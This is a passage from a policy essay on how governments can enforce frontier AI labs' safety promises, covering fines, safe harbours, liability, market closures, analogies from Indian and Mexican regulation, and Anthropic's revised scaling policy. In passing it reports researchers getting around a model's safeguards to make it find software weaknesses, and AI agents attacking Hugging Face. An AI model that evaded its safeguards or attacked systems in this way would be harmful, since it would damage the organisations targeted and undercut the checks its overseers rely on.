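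Regulators need less expertise to enforce these laws when a company's framework is precise, but companies write the frameworks themselves, so punishing departures from them encourages vague wording. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, including by dropping a promise, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In the EU, the Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide documents, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. These violations are easier to prove. To prove a refusal, an official needs only the request and the company's reply. Britain, Brazil or Kenya could adopt the same rule without first hiring a team to test models.

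None of the three laws has much of an enforcement record. New York's is not yet in force, and by December 2026 the Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months. The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, although a breach of another law can support an unfair competition claim. One reason may be that SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when it causes death or injury, so an attack on computers that hurt nobody may not qualify.

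### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour is legal protection for companies that meet a stated standard. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, proposed one for AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would license private bodies to certify developers who chose to take part, and certification would protect those developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a California bill that stalled in committee in 2025, proposed a similar exchange.

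Under a scheme that protects certified labs from lawsuits, a private certifier decides whether a lab meets the standard, and the judge checks only whether the lab had a valid certificate when the harm occurred. Private certifiers could pay higher salaries than a government and revise their standards more quickly as models improve. A lab that broke its promises would lose its certificate and could be sued again.

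This sanction works only where companies already fear lawsuits. A frontier lab would value protection from American juries, but would care little about protection from courts that take twenty years to reach a verdict. A poor country with courts that slow therefore has much less to offer in exchange for certification than California does.

The main argument against a safe harbour is that it removes a reason to take more care than the certifier requires. If a certified model causes harm that nobody anticipated, the victims may have to cover their own losses. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which is how the public often learns what went wrong. A broad safe harbour would end many cases before that stage.

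Certifiers may also become too lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did, if the companies they assess can choose and pay them. This has happened with online privacy, where the American company TRUSTe sold websites a seal certifying their privacy practices. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, perhaps because dubious sites had more reason to buy it.

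A narrower safe harbour would reduce these risks. The government could assign certifiers by lottery and deny protection to any company that lied to its certifier. It could also treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could challenge, which would preserve the victim's right to see internal documents.

### India's one rupee per dropped call

All these routes require proving something about the company's conduct. A regulator could avoid this by charging a company a fixed sum whenever something goes wrong, whoever caused it. India's telecom regulator tried this in October 2015, after customers complained that their calls kept cutting out. From 1 January 2016, operators would have to credit a caller with one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day, and notify the caller by message within four hours.

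Any customer could understand the rule, and nobody had to go to court to get the rupee. The operators sued, lost in the Delhi High Court and appealed. In May 2016 the Supreme Court struck the rule down as "manifestly arbitrary".

Some of the best evidence against the regulator's rule came from its own technical paper on why calls drop, published on 13 November 2015, four weeks after the rule. The paper attributed an average of 36.9% of dropped calls to consumers, but the regulator had justified the rule by describing dropped calls as failures of the operators' service. Nariman (2016) reasoned in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* that an operator could therefore have to compensate a customer for a fault the customer had caused.

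The government's lawyer asked the Court to save the rule by applying it only to the about 63% of dropped calls that were the operators' fault. The Court refused because that would have added an exception the regulator had not written. The rule defined a dropped call as one whose cause lay within the operator's network, which might have supported the narrower reading. But the Court read the rule together with its explanatory memorandum and concluded that operators had to pay for every dropped call.

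The rule also conflicted with an earlier one. Since 2009 the regulator had allowed operators to drop an average of 2% of calls a month, and its technical paper found that nine of the twelve licensed operators met this standard. An operator that dropped 1% of its calls would have met the 2009 standard and still had to pay under the new rule.

Nariman found the amounts arbitrary too. The regulator had not explained why it chose one rupee, why it limited the credits to three calls, or why only the caller should receive money when both people were cut off. A customer whose call failed after a few seconds might have paid four or five paise for it, about a twentieth of a rupee. The government estimated the credits would cost operators about 2.8 billion rupees a year, or 0.3% of their revenue, but the Court held that a small penalty could still be arbitrary.

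The judgment is persuasive about fairness, but the rule could have improved phone service. Suppose an operator drops 100 calls, 63 through its own fault. It pays 100 rupees, but would pay only 37 if it fixed its network, so it has some reason to invest. Economists often defend liability without fault for this reason, and a regulator needs much less technical capacity to enforce it than to prove carelessness. The Indian regulator might have kept this advantage if it had let operators show that a particular drop was not their fault.

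An AI regulator could make the same mistake by fining a lab whenever someone uses its model in a cyberattack. Some attackers steal a model, and others get around safeguards that were reasonable at the time. The regulator should study the causes before it sets the penalty, explain the amount, and let the company try to prove that something else was to blame. It should also avoid penalizing a company for meeting another of its own standards.

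### Nigeria's compensation order

Nigeria's telecom commission adopted a similar idea in March 2026, when it ordered operators to compensate customers directly for poor service. Tens of millions of people have received payments, but that does not show whether service has improved. Improvement also depends on how much each operator pays and whether better service would reduce that amount.

Sending the money to customers rather than the treasury has political advantages. Critics cannot easily accuse the government of inventing breaches to raise revenue, as some suspected when it fined MTN. Customers also have a reason to defend the scheme if operators attack it.

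An operator that challenged the order on the Indian grounds would probably ask who had caused the poor service. Nigeria's commission has an advantage because its site audit found thousands of faults at the masts themselves. Its case would be strongest if it charged operators only for failures of this kind, or for missing a published standard without a good excuse.

Direct compensation would be harder to arrange for AI. Phone companies know who their customers are, and those customers suffer the dropped calls, but an AI model may harm people who have never used it.

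### A court order that helped to clean a river

Courts can change what companies do even where regulators are weak. In 1985 the lawyer M.C. Mehta petitioned India's Supreme Court over pollution in the Ganges. Two years later the Court ordered tanneries in Kanpur to install basic treatment plants or close.

Quy-Toan Do, Shareen Joshi and Samuel Stolper evaluated the Ganges rulings in *Can Environmental Policy Reduce Infant Mortality?* (2018) by comparing changes in the area the rulings targeted with changes elsewhere. River pollution and deaths among babies in their first month both fell after the rulings, and both improvements lasted more than a decade. The government was also building sewage works along the river under a separate plan, so the rulings may not account for all of the improvement.

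The Court set a deadline for the tanneries to install equipment that an official could see, so it did not have to work out how much illness each tannery had caused. A court could similarly order a frontier lab to complete an overdue external audit before releasing another model, without having to decide whether the model was safe.

India's Supreme Court could close Kanpur's tanneries because they were within its jurisdiction. Indian courts cannot close a data centre in Texas, although they could stop a lab from selling its service in India. The Supreme Court also gave the Ganges unusual attention, and a country cannot rely on its highest court to supervise every broken promise.

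### Slow courts, untraceable harm and losses too large to pay

Most cases take much longer than Mehta's. A gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in December 1984. The Indian government claimed $3.3 billion from the parent company, Union Carbide, and settled for $470 million in 1989. The case was still in court in 2023, when India's Supreme Court rejected a request for more compensation.

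Lawsuits can be slow in rich countries too. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in homes, under the same nuisance law that the state now invokes against OpenAI. The case settled in 2019 for $305 million.

Delay reduces deterrence because money a company pays later costs it less today. If a company can earn 10% a year on its capital, a fine due in ten years costs it 39% of the stated amount. The $267 million penalty would have to rise to about $690 million to deter as much as immediate payment. Courts can reduce this effect by charging interest from the date of the breach or making the company deposit money while the case continues.

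Many harms from AI will also be hard to trace. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and could identify OpenAI's agents, but the victims of a fraud may never learn which model wrote the messages that deceived them. If a terrorist uses several models to plan an attack, it may be impossible to tell which of them made a difference. A law could help by requiring labs to keep records of serious misuse and letting courts presume that any missing records would have counted against the lab. An official can check whether records are missing without knowing how the model works.

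The limit on what a company can pay matters most for the largest harms. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus could cost trillions of dollars, and victims who won every lawsuit would still recover only a small fraction of their losses.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe. A lab would then have to pay for the risks it took before a catastrophe left it without the money to do so. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, which takes a great deal of technical expertise. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm, so if the actual harm was small, the damages would usually be far too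 low to reflect the risk of a catastrophe.

Weil also suggested compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a lab's mistakes has a reason to hire experts, inspect the lab and charge it more if it breaks its promises. The regulator only has to check that the lab is insured. But no insurer could cover a loss of trillions of dollars, so insurers would base premiums on the most they might have to pay. Governments would have to prevent breaches that could cause losses above that limit, because nobody could pay for those losses afterwards.

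## Which sanctions a frontier lab would feel

The hypothetical company gained $200 million by skipping its promised tests. OpenAI or Anthropic could gain several times as much from an early release, and both have enough cash to easily pay most fines under current law.

### What two frontier labs earn

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $68 billion a year, or $1.3 billion a week. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it had rented extra computing power at short notice. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that it had $131 billion on hand in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares.

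OpenAI is private, so most of its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

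Direct sales to government are a small part of this business. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, at its maximum of $100 million a year, would be about 0.15% of the company's current revenue. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue tied to Defense Department work were at risk, as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That would still be only a percent or two of the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year.

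### What four weeks' delay costs

No lab has published the cost of delaying a model, but their revenue allows some rough estimates.

*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $44.5 billion to $50.4 billion in the four weeks around the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the model caused the whole rise, a four-week delay would have cost OpenAI four weeks of that extra revenue, or about $460 million. If half of the rise would have happened anyway, the cost would have been about $230 million.

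The figure for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, is higher. Revenue 20% below plan means a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year, or nearly $1 billion every four weeks. But the Journal's sources blamed the model's poor reception for only part of the shortfall, and a company's plans may be too optimistic.

Anthropic's growth suggests an upper limit on the revenue it would lose from a four-week delay to a model. Its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth had come four weeks later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.9 billion lower. Delaying one model would cost less, because customers were also buying more of the models already on sale.

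These are losses of revenue, and a lab that serves fewer customers also spends less, though the savings may be small. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and will owe much of that money even if customers leave.

A delay can also have lasting effects. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. On that estimate, a lab that holds back a leading model for four weeks loses 5% to 10% of the value of its lead. It loses more if customers build their software around a rival's model during the delay, since switching back is expensive.

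How much a lab would feel a sanction depends largely on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. If every lab had to finish the same tests before a release, each would have less to gain by skipping them.

### Fines and lost markets compared

Suppose a lab gains $460 million by releasing a model four weeks early. The regulator that catches most breaches and makes few mistakes has a gap of 0.75 between p and q, so it needs a penalty of about $610 million, assuming it collects the full amount. A regulator with a gap of 0.1 needs a penalty of $4.6 billion.

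California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the state would have to impose it more than 600 times to reach the lower figure. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which at current revenue is about $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic. For Google, whose parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, the maximum is over $12 billion. All three EU fines would be large enough for the better regulator, but only Google's would be large enough for the weaker one.

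The EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue, which makes the fine much smaller for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, a rate of $5.5 billion a year, and 3% of that is $166 million. A law that used the latest quarter instead would avoid this problem.

Losing a national market can cost a lab more than a fine. Anthropic made about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on its IPO filing. A third of its current revenue would be about $22.6 billion a year. The table divides this sum among economies by their share of GDP outside the United States and China, leaving out China because Anthropic does not sell its models there. It then shows how long each market would have to stay closed to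 cost the lab $610 million.

| Market | Share of GDP outside the US and China | Estimated annual revenue | Closure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31% | $7.1 billion | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Germany | 7.5% | $1.7 billion | 19 weeks |
| African Union | 4% | $0.9 billion | 8 months |
| Kenya | 0.2% | $46 million | 13 years |

Germany could plausibly deter this lab on its own, but Kenya could not. The real difference is probably larger, because companies and households in poorer countries likely spend a smaller share of their income on AI. The closures would have to last longer if only part of the lost revenue would have been profit.

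### What labs appear to fear

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Lawyers list risks partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence of what its managers worry about. The managers' reactions to real threats are more informative. The table ranks six sanctions from most to least feared, based on the evidence so far.

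| Sanction | Main evidence | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or suspended model | Anthropic made concessions within three weeks | Observed once |
| Lost enterprise customers | Anthropic went to court but kept its safety limits | Observed once |
| Lost access to a large market | OpenAI threatened to leave the EU, then stayed | Observed |
| Staff departures | OpenAI's staff forced its board to reverse a decision | Observed, but not over a broken promise |
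| Personal liability of executives | Threats against local staff worked on other technology companies | Inferred |
| Fines | Most are small compared with the labs' cash | Inferred |

The best evidence on **suspension** comes from June 2026, when Anthropic had just released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify weaknesses in software, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

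Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised American agencies early access to its most advanced models, prompt reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the planned share offering gave the company another reason to end the dispute.

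Anthropic had refused to drop two safety limits it considered essential, even though the Pentagon threatened it with exclusion. The June demands called for more of the safety work it already did, so the two cases don't show that a suspension hurts more than exclusion.

The government may also have overreacted. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for a model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, objected that nobody outside the government could see how it had judged the danger. A lab that cannot predict what will lead to a suspension has reason to stay on good terms with officials, but less reason to keep any particular promise.

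**Customers.** The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label required defence contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March, ten days after Hegseth announced the ban. Its lawyer told the court that one financial services firm had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Rao warned that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse".

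Customers did not leave en masse. Rijo reports that by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous year, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. The company had good reason to stress the danger in court, and the judge's temporary block on the ban may have prevented some of the losses. According to Nolan, Anthropic still told investors in October that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

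**Market access.** Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign and kept doing business in Europe, so a large market does not guarantee that every lab will cooperate.

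**Staff.** In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. Few outside regulators could put that much pressure on a lab, but the staff were defending their chief executive and had not accused the company of breaking a safety promise. A single resignation has much less effect. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit before the share offering, warning that labs are "gambling with our lives", but the offering went ahead and was the largest on record.

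**Personal liability.** No government has tested personal liability on the head of a frontier lab, so its place in the table is a guess. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their stores after the authorities threatened their local employees with prosecution. Threats against individuals can work, but this case also shows how easily a government can abuse them. A safer law would punish only executives who knowingly signed a false statement about their company's safety work.

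Lobbying suggests that AI companies and their backers fear regulation for reasons other than fines. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes what its backers regard as excessive state regulation. Its initial budget was a hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation, so the donors were probably more worried about rules that would slow them down than about fines. Anthropic supports some regulation, but *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it too warned investors that strict Western rules could help competitors elsewhere develop and grow faster.

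### Obstacles for a small state

A lab that dislikes a country's rules can leave. If Kenya demanded changes that cost Anthropic $100 million a year, the company would save money by leaving and giving up the $46 million it might earn there. Kenya would then lose access to the model, and the lab would have no reason to keep its promise. Giving Kenya a copy of an audit the lab already has to complete for someone else would cost almost nothing, so demanding one is much less likely to make the lab leave.

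Some users will get around a ban, as Italian programmers did when ChatGPT was unavailable in 2023. Others will download an open-weight model, which may have weaker safeguards than the banned product. A ban also has to cover a lab's partners, since about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through companies such as Amazon and Google.

The greater danger for many small states is retaliation by the United States. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations target American technology companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips, which countries need to build their own AI systems.

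Even the EU has faced reprisals. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 under its law on online content. Later that month the United States imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped create the law, and on four campaigners.

A small state could lose more from a trade dispute with the United States than the lab it was trying to punish. The United States bought about $740 million of goods from Kenya in 2024. If trade stayed the same, an extra 10% US tariff would add about $74 million a year to the cost of those goods, which is more than Anthropic might earn in Kenya.

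Washington rejected global oversight in New Delhi, but in June 2026 it set out its own approach to the security of advanced AI in an executive order. Anthropic's promise of early access came weeks later. A foreign government might avoid some friction by accepting the tests that American agencies already run. It would still have no protection if those agencies stopped testing, or if Washington again cut off foreign users without warning, as it did in June.

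### Where small states have leverage

Small states have more power together than the figure for Kenya suggests. The African Union's members could deter the lab in the example by closing their markets for about eight months, if they all took part and users did not find other ways to reach the model. The United States would also find it harder to retaliate against dozens of governments at once. But it could offer one member a trade deal to drop out, just as a lab could offer that member a discount.

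Amazon and Google, which distribute Anthropic's models, often have more to lose in a country than Anthropic does, including offices, staff and long-term contracts. A government could require them to stop selling a model whose developer had missed an audit deadline, which would give them a reason to press the developer to comply. The Pentagon's ban put a similar duty on suppliers. Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, told the court that the order created urgent compliance costs, according to S&P Global.

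A small market also matters more if other countries might copy its rules. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, which planned to make technology companies pay for news. It stayed and signed deals with publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and restored it after the government agreed to amend the law. Canada still passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta, Facebook's owner, removed news from its platforms there. Canada's experience may have discouraged other governments from passing such laws.

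Meta also warned in 2025 that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, where three regulators had fined it a total of $290 million. It did not carry out the threat and later settled one of the cases. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and millions of Facebook users, so a smaller country could not count on the same result. But the case shows that a threat to leave can be a bargaining position, even from a company that has removed a service elsewhere.

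### How labs differ

A listed company has to tell investors about serious threats to its business, so a sanction quickly becomes public and can affect its share price. At Anthropic, however, investors could not replace management if the share price fell. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can generally choose most of the directors.

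OpenAI may currently be easier to hurt through its investors, although it is private. It has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. A credible finding that it had broken a safety promise could make it more expensive to raise that money. The same finding would matter less to Google, which can pay for its AI work from advertising revenue. But an EU fine would hurt Google more, because the EU bases the maximum fine on the whole company's turnover.

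Chinese labs respond to different pressures. Many of them release their best models for anyone to download, and a foreign government cannot recall the copies. The United States also has less left to threaten a company with once it has sanctioned it. It put Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, on its export blacklist in January 2025. A Chinese lab would probably feel it most if it were stopped from offering a new service at home, a sanction only Beijing can impose.

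## Combining the sanctions without discouraging promises

A lab that expects punishment for broken promises may decide to promise less. It can refuse to sign, insist on vaguer wording, or drop promises it has already made. Because the commitments are voluntary, a government that punishes breaches too harshly could be left with nothing to enforce.

The public would lose little if sanctions deterred promises that companies never meant to keep, but unenforceable promises have sometimes changed what labs do. Anthropic (2026) credited its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it published in 2023, with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on these documents, so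 a government that deters labs from making promises may also lose material for future laws.

### What makes a company sign

The deterrence condition applies to a company that has already made a promise. Before that, the company has to decide whether to make one. Suppose that keeping the promise costs it c, that signing brings benefits worth b, and that refusing to sign would cost it r in extra paperwork or lost business. A company that signs and keeps its word also risks a wrongful sanction, which costs it sqF on average. So an honest company signs if:

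**b + r ≥ c + sqF**

A penalty much larger than deterrence requires can drive away companies that would have kept their word. Suppose a promise costs $2 million to keep, and the regulator punishes 95% of breaches and 5% of honest companies and collects every penalty in full. A penalty of about $2.2 million is then enough to deter a breach. If the penalty is $10 million, an honest company expects to lose $500,000 to mistaken penalties, so it will sign only if signing is worth at least $2.5 million to it. With a $3 million penalty, that minimum falls to $2.15 million.

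The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied the other side of the condition, the cost of refusing. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), they modelled a regulator that offers a polluting company a voluntary agreement. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory limit. The company accepts if the cost of the agreement is no more than the cost of the mandatory limit multiplied by the chance that the legislature imposes it.

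Suppose an AI law would require safety tests that cost a lab $300 million, but the lab could do equivalent tests for $200 million by choosing its own methods. If the law has a 10% chance of passing, the lab will accept a promise that costs it up to $30 million. At 50%, it will accept one that costs up to $150 million. Above two thirds, it would rather promise the full $200 million of tests than wait for the law.

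In this model, both sides can gain from an agreement because a voluntary approach is cheaper than legislation. But if the threat of legislation is weak and the company has most of the bargaining power, the regulator may settle for much less than a good law would require. The regulator can also offer a subsidy instead of a threat, but this makes sense only if public money is not too scarce.

The basic model has one company, but a threat of legislation usually applies to a whole industry. Each company would then prefer that the others make the promises that prevent the legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies would still have reason to join, while the rest could benefit without doing anything. A penalty only for companies that refuse to sign would reduce this free-riding.

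In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Thomas Lyon allows for the less optimistic possibility that voluntary agreements are weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition has ruled out a tax. In that case, companies know there is little threat behind the agreement.

### Two voluntary programmes in Mexico

León, in central Mexico, had about 1,200 leather tanneries, most with fewer than 15 workers. Between 1987 and 1997, the authorities negotiated four voluntary agreements with the tanners and promised not to punish them while each agreement ran. Blackman (2007), in *Voluntary Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries*, reports that the tanners broke nearly all of their commitments. The authorities also broke many of their own, such as promises to issue discharge standards and build treatment plants.

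Most of the tanners did keep one promise from the first agreement, to install sedimentation tanks, which the city urgently needed to stop its sewers from clogging. When the rest of that agreement failed, the authorities extended it by two years. They negotiated a third agreement after thousands of migratory birds died at a reservoir polluted with tannery waste. For the fourth, they required individual tanners to sign in place of their trade associations, but by then the tanners had broken three agreements without serious consequences.

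Mexico's national environmental inspectorate, PROFEPA, had more power. Its Clean Industry programme, which began in 1992, works as follows:

1. A plant volunteers and pays an accredited private inspector to audit it.
2. The plant agrees in writing to fix every violation by a set date.
3. PROFEPA promises not to punish those violations before that date.
4. If the plant fixes them, it receives a certificate that it can use in advertising and that exempts it from inspections for two years.

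Participation grew from 77 plants in 1992 to about 3,500 in 2005. Critics suspected that only clean plants were joining, to get good publicity at little cost. Blackman compared 541 participants with 61,280 other plants and found that PROFEPA had fined 20% of the participants and 4% of the others. After allowing for differences such as size and industry, he found that a fine more than doubled a plant's chance of joining over the next three years. This fits Segerson and Miceli's theory that a threat makes companies sign.

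But signing did not seem to change the plants much in the long run. Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries*, used data from the programme's first decade on more than 100,000 facilities. According to their published summary, plants that had completed the programme were not fined at a substantially lower rate than plants that had never joined. Fines are an imperfect measure of pollution because they depend on where inspectors go, but reliable emissions data for individual plants did not exist.

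The programme may still have helped PROFEPA use its inspectors better. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, a study in the American Economic Review, found patterns consistent with certification letting the regulator concentrate on uncertified plants. It also found that the share prices of listed companies rose on news linked to their certification.

Blackman attributes the difference between the two programmes largely to the threat of enforcement. PROFEPA regularly imposed heavy fines and dealt with large plants that it could find easily, while León's regulators used voluntary agreements because they could not enforce the law. A government with few AI experts risks repeating León's mistake. If it cannot impose even a small penalty for a missed deadline, negotiating a longer list of promises will not help. It should also not reward signatories with a two-year exemption from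 checks, since they are most likely to break their promises during that period.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further, and it implied that it would pause if it could not add them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

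The company gave three main reasons. First, it had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

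The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to grade its own progress toward them.

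Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. But they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs would weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also noted that outsiders would review the new risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

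The old commitment was weaker than many people had believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Ayobami (2025) criticised this clause in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* ten months before the change. Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people think the commitment was binding.

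No government had attached a penalty to the pause, so sanctions did not cause Anthropic's retreat. Anthropic retreated because of the burden of keeping the promise alone. A sanction that applied only to Anthropic would have made it riskier to keep the commitment on its books without slowing its rivals, and might have led the company to drop it sooner. A rule that applied to every lab would have addressed the company's stated reason for retreating.

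The case also shows the danger of using a company's own judgement as a trigger. Williams and Freund describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. A fine for failing to pause would have strengthened that incentive. A government should tie its penalties to events that the company does not define, such as the date an outside report is due.

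### How to keep promises coming

A government could ask every large lab to commit to naming an external auditor, delivering its report by a fixed date, reporting serious incidents on time, and publishing a safety framework. Only these minimum commitments would carry fines or exclusion. If a lab promised more, the worst penalty for breaking the extra promises would be public naming. Anthropic could then keep an ambitious roadmap without risking a fine for every goal it missed. Because the minimum would be the same for every large lab, none would have to bear the burden alone, at least among those that want to do business in the country.

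If a government fines a company for not signing, the promise is no longer voluntary, and the government needs a law that requires it. A milder approach is to make the process slower for companies that don't sign. For example, they could still sell to the government but would have to prove their safety separately for each contract.

A lab could agree to announce any weakening of a promise 90 days before it takes effect and to remain bound in the meantime. Customers and governments would have time to object or make other plans, and the lab could not escape a deadline by withdrawing the promise the day before. Strengthening a promise would need no notice. Anthropic had revised version 3.0 of its safety policy three times by 26 May 2026, and it publishes marked-up copies showing the changes. These copies help readers spot a weaker promise, but a government would need them before the changes take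 effect to do anything about it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest example of giving developers benefits for signing. The AI Act already imposes legal duties on developers, and the code gives them a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. Other developers have to show how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement everything.

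The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including most of the leading Western labs. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. So legal consequences did not deter most leading Western labs from signing, although the law behind the code may have influenced them more than the benefits of signing.

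Besides fining developers, the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time but remains bound by the Act.

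Even the EU is short of experts. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began. Asking signatories fewer questions saves time for both the unit and the companies. A smaller country could offer a similar bargain by accepting one audit report for all its ministries and regulators.

### Responsive regulation with borrowed strength

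The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite helped develop responsive regulation, in which the regulator adjusts its response to how a company behaves. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to penalties if persuasion fails, and stops the company from operating if penalties fail too. When the company reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures.

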